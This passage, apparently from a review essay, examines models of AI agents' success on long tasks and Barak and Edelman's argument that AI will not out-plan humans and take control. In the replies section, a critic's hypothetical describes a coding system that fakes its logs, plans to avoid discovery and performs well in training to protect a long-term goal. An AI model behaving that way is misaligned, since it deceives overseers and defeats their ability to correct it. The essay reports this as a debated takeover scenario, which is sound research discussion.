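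where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, except that the clock counts human working time.

A task twice as long contains the same risk twice, so

$$S(2t) = S(t)^2.$$

An agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time can't complete a 16-hour task as reliably by treating it as two eight-hour tasks in a row. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

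The model also predicts the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 52 seconds.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.32, a difference Ord considers within the margin of error. He drew the exponential curve over METR's results for six models and judged that it fitted about as well overall as METR's own curve, better for some models and worse for others. The exponential curve has one adjustable number per model, while METR's has two. But Ord did no formal statistical comparison and called the result only suggestive.

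If the model is right, it suggests that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

### Does the failure rate fall as a task goes on?

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) tried a slightly more flexible model on the same data. The *Weibull* curve, a standard tool for studying how machines and people survive over time, is

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}},$$

where *s* sets the timescale. When $\kappa$ is 1, this is Ord's model. When $\kappa$ is greater than 1, the hazard rate rises over time, as it does for an ageing car. When it is less than 1, the hazard rate falls, so whatever has survived so far is likely to survive a good while longer.

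Hamilton estimated that $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but Hamilton found no sign that $\kappa$ changed with a model's size.

The table shows what these numbers imply when the 50% horizon is held fixed.

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Weibull, κ = 0.37 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
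|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 9% | 22% | 11% |

A low $\kappa$ therefore means higher success rates on long tasks and lower ones on short tasks. The curves are hard to tell apart near the 50% horizon, where most of the useful data are. The Weibull curve fitted better than METR's for seven language models and worse for seven others, and a joint analysis slightly favoured METR's.

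The result persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. He was convinced because $\kappa$ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have been weaker evidence, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He also pointed out that the choice of curve matters a lot at high reliability, and much useful work needs at least 99% reliability. The 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve than under METR's, and the data can't show which curve is right.

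### How people's success falls with length

METR also plotted the success rate of the people it had timed. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and, as Ord noted, still more than 20% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives of 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard predicts

$$0.5^8 \approx 0.4\%.$$

Ord gives 6.25%, but he gets this by halving the success rate each time the length doubles, whereas his own rule squares it. Hamilton's value of $\kappa$ for humans predicts 22%, which agrees with the curve.

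One explanation is that people are better than AI systems at noticing and repairing their mistakes. Someone who has worked on a problem for six hours may also understand it well enough to make fewer new mistakes.

The same curve could come from a mixture of people with different levels of skill, none of whom gets more reliable as a task goes on. Suppose that 30% of the people have a constant hazard with a half-life of 24 hours, and the other 70% have one with a half-life of 52 minutes. Together they succeed on

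$$0.3 \times 0.5^{1.5/24} + 0.7 \times 0.5^{90/52} \approx 50\%$$

of 1.5-hour tasks, and on about 21% of 12-hour tasks, because almost everyone who succeeds at that length belongs to the skilled group. A 28-fold difference in half-life is large, but the people also worked on different tasks, and some tasks are much harder per hour than others.

METR's payment scheme may also have distorted the curve. It rewarded people for finishing tasks successfully and quickly, so someone who was stuck could earn more by guessing or giving up early and moving on. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that many failures seemed to happen this way, or because the person lacked the right expertise. METR paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task and would have expected a human horizon of around eight hours. It measured 1.5 hours, which it considers artificially low, and it warns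 against comparing that figure directly with AI models' horizons.

The pass mark for the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks was the average score that people achieved in about eight hours. Setting the mark there means that about half of those attempts would be expected to pass, which would keep the human success rate higher on long tasks if the curve includes them. The human curve clearly falls more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, but it is therefore poor evidence that better recovery is the reason.

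In 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues avoided some of these problems by giving human experts and AI agents the same seven RE-Bench problems and varying the time allowed. The experts gained more from extra time. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but with eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agents.

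METR's 2025 paper similarly found that every AI model it tested did better with a larger token budget, but most stopped improving well before they reached the limit. Models' time horizons have grown more than tenfold since then, so the point at which people overtake agents has very probably moved, possibly a long way.

### Running the same task twice

Tasks can differ in difficulty just as people differ in skill, and this creates the same problem for the AI curves. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. It then succeeds on 55% of one-hour tasks, 38% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. A constant hazard would give 30% at two hours (55% squared), so the hazard seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

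*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that measuring the curve more accurately can't reveal how the hazard changes within a task. For example, if METR's formula has a slope *β* of 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising, because a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce exactly the same curve in each case. A Weibull fit with $\kappa$ below 1 therefore doesn't show that agents get more reliable as they work.

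Repeated runs of the same task can also be used to test whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task involve the same total risk as one run of a similar two-hour task, so the chance of succeeding on both runs should equal the chance of succeeding once at two hours. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two one-hour runs should match a single task of less than two hours. If it falls, they should match one of more than two hours.

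In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty *Z*, and the chance of success is $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$, where *k* describes how the hazard changes within a task. The chance of succeeding twice is then

$$\left(e^{-Z(t/s)^k}\right)^2 = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}\,t/s\right)^k},$$

so two runs at length *t* match one run at length $2^{1/k}\,t$, whatever the mixture of difficulties.

Zhao applied this to METR's published runs. None of the analyses used as formal evidence showed a falling hazard for any model. For the five most capable models in the original data, the chance of succeeding in both of two runs typically matched the chance of completing one task only about 1.3 times as long, which points to a rising hazard. That would fit Sinha and colleagues' adding experiment, in which models became less accurate turn by turn.

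The evidence from the larger suite is weaker. The main analysis suggested a rising hazard for nine of the suite's ten most capable models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that separate runs of a task are independent and that the mix of task difficulties is the same at every length.

Zhao can draw conclusions about what happens *within* a task only by assuming that a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a longer one. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so the result could instead mean that tasks get harder for AI agents faster than they get longer for people. An experiment that cut the same tasks off at several points and ran each version many times would be much more convincing. The paper is also a recent preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, coding and drafting.

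### Why AI agents fail on long tasks

Success curves show how often agents fail, but not why. METR's researchers read a sample of failed runs by two older models and labeled each failure with one main cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (late 2023) | o1 (late 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
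| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Only 10 of the 63 failures were put down mainly to planning. The later model had largely stopped repeating failed actions, but half of its failures came from giving up or submitting an answer without checking it. (It also solved more tasks, so its failures were on harder ones.)

These labels don't explain why failures become more common as tasks get longer. At least five causes are plausible, and several could operate at once.

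Longer tasks may need more judgment. A ten-line function is easy to specify and check, while a day's project involves many unspecified design choices. METR scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource that is easy to waste. Each additional kind lowered success by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. However, METR chose these features partly because it expected them to cause trouble for AI agents. A direct test would give agents two versions of the same task, one with every requirement made explicit. If judgment is the problem, the difference in success between the two versions should grow with task length.

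AI agents may also fail long tasks because they lack specialised knowledge, since many of METR's long tasks involve areas such as cryptography. An agent without the necessary knowledge should fail the same task every time and start to succeed when someone supplies that knowledge. Lack of knowledge seems unlikely to be the main cause of failure on these tasks. When METR gave some of its own software problems to outside contractors and AI models, the models knew the tools, which the contractors often didn't, but struggled with the wider context of the project.

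In the half-life model, failures come from chance errors, which should make results vary between runs, so that trying again often works. GPT-5's results suggest that chance is only part of the explanation, because it never succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. According to Zhao, all of an agent's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases in METR's data, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

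A long run can also take a model into situations unlike anything in its training, including a record full of its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this by editing the record in their adding task. On a real project, a similar test could stop an agent halfway and let some copies continue with the original record and others with a clean summary of the same progress. If the copies with the summary did better, that would suggest the original record was contributing to the difficulty.

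Finally, agents may manage time and effort badly. A five-minute script can just be written, but someone with eight hours to speed up a program has to decide which ideas to try and when to drop one. An agent might give up too early or persist with a failed approach. Researchers could test for this by having a person or a simple program tell the agent how much time remains and when to change course, without helping with the work itself. Poor time management might also explain why people gained more than agents from extra time on RE-Bench, though people learning better during the task would explain it equally well.

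### Why human time is a poor measure of planning difficulty

A task can take a person a long time without needing much planning, as a large Tower of Hanoi does. Some of the time METR measures also has little to do with the task's main problem. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficulty for AI models changes with human time, without assuming, as METR does, that it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it did rise this way, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly increased. They conclude that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

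The time also depends on who does the task. On METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. One problem, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. The AI models tested failed it in about 30 attempts. The models' results agreed better with the contractors' times than with the maintainers', so a time horizon is closer to the time a newcomer would need than to an experienced employee's.

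Horizons can differ greatly between fields. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, cites a rough calculation that applied METR's approach to chess. By that calculation, computers of the early 1990s had horizons of hours or days, because they could already beat people who thought for a long time. By contrast, Epoch AI also mentions a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of under two minutes. In 2025, people completed about 73% of them and the best AI systems slightly over 40%. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

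### Can a time horizon be infinite?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argues that a sufficiently general AI system would have an infinite time horizon. If a system can do every task that human experts can, with at least an 80% chance of success each time, then no task is long enough to bring its success rate below 80%. An exponential trend stays finite at every date, so a forecast that the horizon will become infinite by some date must assume that growth eventually becomes faster than exponential.

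The usual objection is that every system makes some mistakes it can't repair. If each hour carries even a tiny, constant chance of such a mistake, the chance of success approaches zero as tasks get longer, so the horizon is finite. In Ord's original model, the horizon is infinite only if the hazard rate is exactly zero.

Neither argument settles the question, since it depends on how the hazard rate changes. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of failing in the first hour, 10% in the second, 5% in the third, and so on, halving every hour. Its chance of never failing is

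$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times \dots \approx 65\%.$$

An agent can have an 80% horizon of one hour and an infinite 50% horizon without ever being completely free of risk, but only if its hazard falls quickly enough. With a Weibull curve, success approaches zero as tasks get longer for any positive $\kappa$, even the human value of 0.37.

People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a fixed success rate may be the wrong standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI reliability with human reliability at each task length. By this measure, progress has been much steeper than METR's figures suggest, and the post argues that the resulting time horizons fit a faster-than-exponential trend better than METR's do.

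Hamilton's numbers show why such a measure would rise steeply. If people have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and $\kappa$ = 0.37, an AI system with a 50% horizon of two hours and $\kappa$ = 0.6 is more reliable than people on tasks of up to about three hours. This crossover rises to 19 hours if the system's 50% horizon is four hours, and to 340 hours if it is 12 hours. Each doubling of the system's 50% horizon multiplies the crossover about sixfold. If people and the system had the same $\kappa$, whichever had the longer 50% horizon would be more reliable at every task length.

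At 340 hours, though, both curves put the chance of success below 1%, and tasks of that length are far longer than any METR has tested. The result also depends heavily on the human curve, which is affected by the problems with payment and expertise. In a discussion titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* (more than 800,000 years), the measure's proposer agreed that better human data are needed and that the current horizon estimates are quite sensitive to them. Using a stronger human baseline moved the estimated date at which AI systems reach human level from early to late 2026.

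## Does more computation give an advantage in long-range planning?

More computation lets a planner search further and check more of its steps, but neither helps much if nobody can predict the plan's results. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argued that AI systems will therefore not far outdo people at long-range strategy. They were responding to the fear that an AI system could out-plan humanity and take control from it.

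### The argument

Barak and Edelman sort goals by how soon someone can judge the result. Designing a bridge, writing a program and winning a game of chess are short-term goals, because anyone can check the result when the work is done. Raising a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Their argument runs as follows:

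1. The further ahead anyone tries to predict a complicated system, the less certain the outcome, until no method beats a simple rule of thumb.
2. Beyond that point, more data and more computation stop helping.
3. Companies and countries are systems of this kind, because their fortunes depend for years on many people who are hard to predict.
4. An AI system's main advantage over people is that it can process a lot of information quickly.
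5. AI systems should therefore have a large lead over people on short tasks and a small one on long-range strategy.

People will also have AI tools, so a long-range AI planner should be compared with people who use short-term AI. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can justify a proposal, such as selling at a loss, by a measurable result, such as a gain in market share. An AI chief executive would have an advantage only if it found strategies with no such justification, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only in light of a huge tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games.

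Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors scored 1.2 above, though the executives earned three times as much. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores.

This is weak evidence. Companies choose executives for many qualities at once, and hardly anyone is in the top 0.1% for all of them. In the same data, executives' average scores rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest. We can also infer little from differences among people about a system that processes far more information than any person.

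### The mathematics of chaotic systems

The first premise has an exact version for *chaotic* systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that an error of $\delta_0$ in the starting position grows by a factor of *g* at each step, and that a prediction is useless once the error reaches $\Delta$. The prediction then lasts for

$$N = \frac{\ln(\Delta/\delta_0)}{\ln g}$$

steps. Since $\delta_0$ appears only inside the logarithm, each tenfold gain in precision adds the same number of steps.

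Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how quickly a small error in a ball's position grows as the ball bounces between three round discs. Two balls on parallel paths, a tiny distance *x* apart, hit a disc of radius *R* at points where the direction its edge faces differs by an angle of at least *x/R*. The bounce doubles this angle, so after travelling a distance *L* to the next disc, the balls are at least $(2L/R)\,x$ apart. With a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce.

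| Error at the start | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |

Measuring the ball's position to the width of an atom instead of a millimetre is ten million times more precise, and it extends the prediction by ten bounces. More computation can't extend it further, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring the ball's position more precisely without making its velocity less certain.

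More precise weather forecasts also require more computation. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, explain that doubling a weather model's resolution in all three dimensions takes about eight times as much computation. If that halved the error, and errors doubled every two days, eight times the computation would extend the forecast by two days, and 64 times would extend it by four.

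Logarithmic growth is the favourable case. In the atmosphere, small-scale errors seem to grow faster than large-scale ones, so each gain in precision may extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error adds four days, the second adds two, the third adds one, and so on, the total gain never reaches eight days, however precise the measurements. Meteorologists have long held that an effect of this kind limits detailed weather forecasts to about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite an estimate that even a tenfold cut in today's starting errors would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics only to about 15 days.

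### Replies to the argument

Several readers objected that the argument would also imply that people differ little in long-range planning, which is hard to reconcile with business talent or military genius. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a short reply to arguments of this type, points out that if "humans" replaced "superintelligence" throughout, the same reasoning would conclude that people can't plan either.

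Barak answered that he doesn't deny leaders differ in talent, but he thinks success comes from a match between a person and a situation. He notes that Steve Jobs did far better at Apple than at NeXT, his other computer company. A critic replied that mathematicians also prove one great theorem and fail to make progress on another problem, yet a large enough gap in talent can still produce very lopsided results.

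A second objection is that people may be far from the limit of what is predictable. Some things can be predicted very far ahead, such as the sun lasting billions more years. Economies and technologies have also kept growing instead of varying randomly around an average. Barak answered that a fairly simple rule captures the predictable part of a long-range prediction, and that the chaotic part is noise in the long run. Complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, so he expects the simple rule to account for most of the accuracy.

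That answer assumes that people have already found the simple rules. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) question the opposite assumption, that there is "ample headroom" above human ability in nearly every field. *Chaos Alone* argues that nobody has shown how much regularity remains to be found, and that any argument that little remains must also allow for the scientific progress people still expect to make.

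A planner can also make a chaotic system more predictable. For example, vibrating the pivot of a double pendulum fast enough holds the pendulum upright. Heninger observes that professional pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table by catching it with the flippers and sending it up ramps that return it to the flippers. If the error in the ball's position grew fivefold with each bounce, a player who could correct it to within 1 mm after every bounce would keep it within 5 mm however long the game lasted.

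Long-range success therefore doesn't always require long-range prediction. But Barak and Edelman expect people with AI advisers to manage plans well when they work through frequent corrections, each judged by a measurable result. The possibility of frequent correction is thus a better objection to the claim that long plans are futile than to the claim that AI systems would have no great advantage in making them.

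Critics also argued that a small lead can decide a contest. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy may win a battle, and an investor with slightly better price forecasts can make a fortune. The value of a small lead depends on how often the planner can use it. Someone who wins 51% of independent even bets has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 of them, but only a 54% chance after 25. Traders make thousands of such bets, while a chief executive may make only a few decisions that determine the company's future. In a related exchange about hacking, Barak replied that attackers and defenders would both have AI tools, which would strengthen both sides without necessarily favouring either.

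Barak and Edelman expect powerful systems to train on short tasks, because a reward at the end of a long task gives too little signal, as with the combination lock. The last objection, from one critic, is that such a system could still learn to plan far ahead. Suppose a company rewards a coding system for good results, discovers months later that some of the programs it wrote had faked their own logs, and trains the system not to do that. The training might produce an honest system, or one that plans far enough ahead to avoid discovery. A system that already had a long-term goal would also have a reason to perform well in training, since training might change the goal if it performed poorly.

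The authors answered that this would defeat their claim only if it happened in nearly every powerful system, and that companies would have strong reasons to prevent it because they would bear much of the cost. They also think a system trained on a short-term objective will by default pursue only that objective. For example, a language model could make its later words easy to predict by writing "blah" over and over, but GPT-3 doesn't, because its training scored each prediction separately.

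Events since 2022 have weakened the expectation that training would stay limited to short tasks. Developers now train models on the outcomes of longer tasks, and the time horizons that METR measures have grown quickly. But METR's tasks are still short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense, because a program can score the result as soon as the work is finished. Barak and Edelman predicted rapid progress on such tasks for AI engineers, and this progress is not direct evidence about AI chief executives.

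### Returns in chess and Go

Chess has no hidden information and no chance, so it shows what more search achieves when the world is fully predictable. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* reports how well one trained network plays against Stockfish at different search budgets.

| Searches per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
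| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

A lead of 141 points corresponds to an expected score of 69%, counting a draw as half a win, and a lead of 41 points to 56%. The gains from more computation shrank but were still substantial at the largest budget. Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points, so the difference between the last two gains is uncertain. At the two largest budgets, the program ran several searches in parallel without access to each other's latest results, which may have weakened its play.

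Thompson and colleagues found a similar pattern in the history of game programs. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points in chess and 246 in Go, or about 73 and 74 points per doubling. Algorithms also improved over the same decades, so these figures probably overstate the effect of computation.

In both games, a planner has to multiply its computation to gain a fixed number of rating points. Exponential growth in the number of possible moves can produce these diminishing returns, so they don't show that the world is unpredictable. One side can also still dominate. By the usual rating formula, the network with 100,000 searches per move would score about 99% against the same network with 100. Diminishing returns are therefore not enough to support Barak and Edelman's conclusion, which requires either that extra computation nearly stops helping at long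 range or that a modest lead doesn't decide the result.

Chess is also evidence against the idea that people with AI tools can always keep up with AI alone. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a person and a program used to beat programs alone, but no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person would no longer contribute anything.

### Returns in weather forecasting

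Weather forecasting is a good test of the first two premises because forecasters have decades of records for each distance into the future. Thompson and colleagues compared the US weather agency's computing power with its errors in forecasting temperature. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with the following reductions in average error.

| Days ahead | Reduction in error (°F) |
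|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.30 |

Within this range, the benefit hardly shrank as forecasts reached further ahead, but it was small throughout. In 2017 the average error three days ahead was 3.0°F, and on the fitted trends it rose by about 0.5°F with each further day. Ten times the computing power therefore let forecasters predict roughly two-thirds of a day further ahead with about the same accuracy. Satellites and other instruments also improved over the period, so computation alone may have achieved less than that.

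Seven days is well within the supposed two-week limit on weather forecasting. Vonich and Hakim tested whether that limit is real. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to make 732 forecasts from starting times throughout 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. This cut the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%. In a subset of 61 forecasts that they adjusted over a longer period with higher-precision arithmetic, the error at 15 days was about the same as the ordinary forecast's error at five, and the forecasts still had some skill at 33 days.

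Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depended on knowing the outcome. The adjusted starting conditions helped a second model, Pangu-Weather, much less. The largest reduction in its error was 21%, four days ahead, so many of the adjustments must have compensated for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting errors in the recorded weather. GraphCast's grid is also too coarse to represent the small-scale processes in which errors are thought to grow fastest. The study gives some reason to doubt that two weeks is a hard limit for large weather patterns, but it doesn't show that more computation would get past it.

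### Politics, business and games with many players

Barak and Edelman's claim concerns settings where people respond to one another, and there is less evidence about those. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that no method can answer, and to work on those in between. In the forecasting tournaments that Tetlock helped run in the 2010s, the best forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead. Better judgement can thus greatly extend the useful range of a political forecast, at least within a year. The result doesn't show whether the best forecasters keep any lead at five or ten years, the range that matters for a national strategy.

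Games with several players add alliances and deception. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate with and betray one another, and scored more than twice the human players' average. When a reader mentioned Meta's work, Barak replied that the program's planning component looks no further ahead than AlphaZero does, and that the main advance was combining that component with a language model. Diplomacy also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so winning it is a short-term goal by his definition.

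A simulated business would come closer to the two-firm comparison. Researchers could give one AI system different amounts of computation, vary how unpredictable the customers and competitors are, and see whether the extra profit from computation shrinks as the simulated period lengthens. Barak and Edelman call for similar research on how noise affects learning systems of different sizes. Showing that a newer model earns more than an older one over a simulated year wouldn't be enough, because the newer model might just be better at setting each day's prices and orders.
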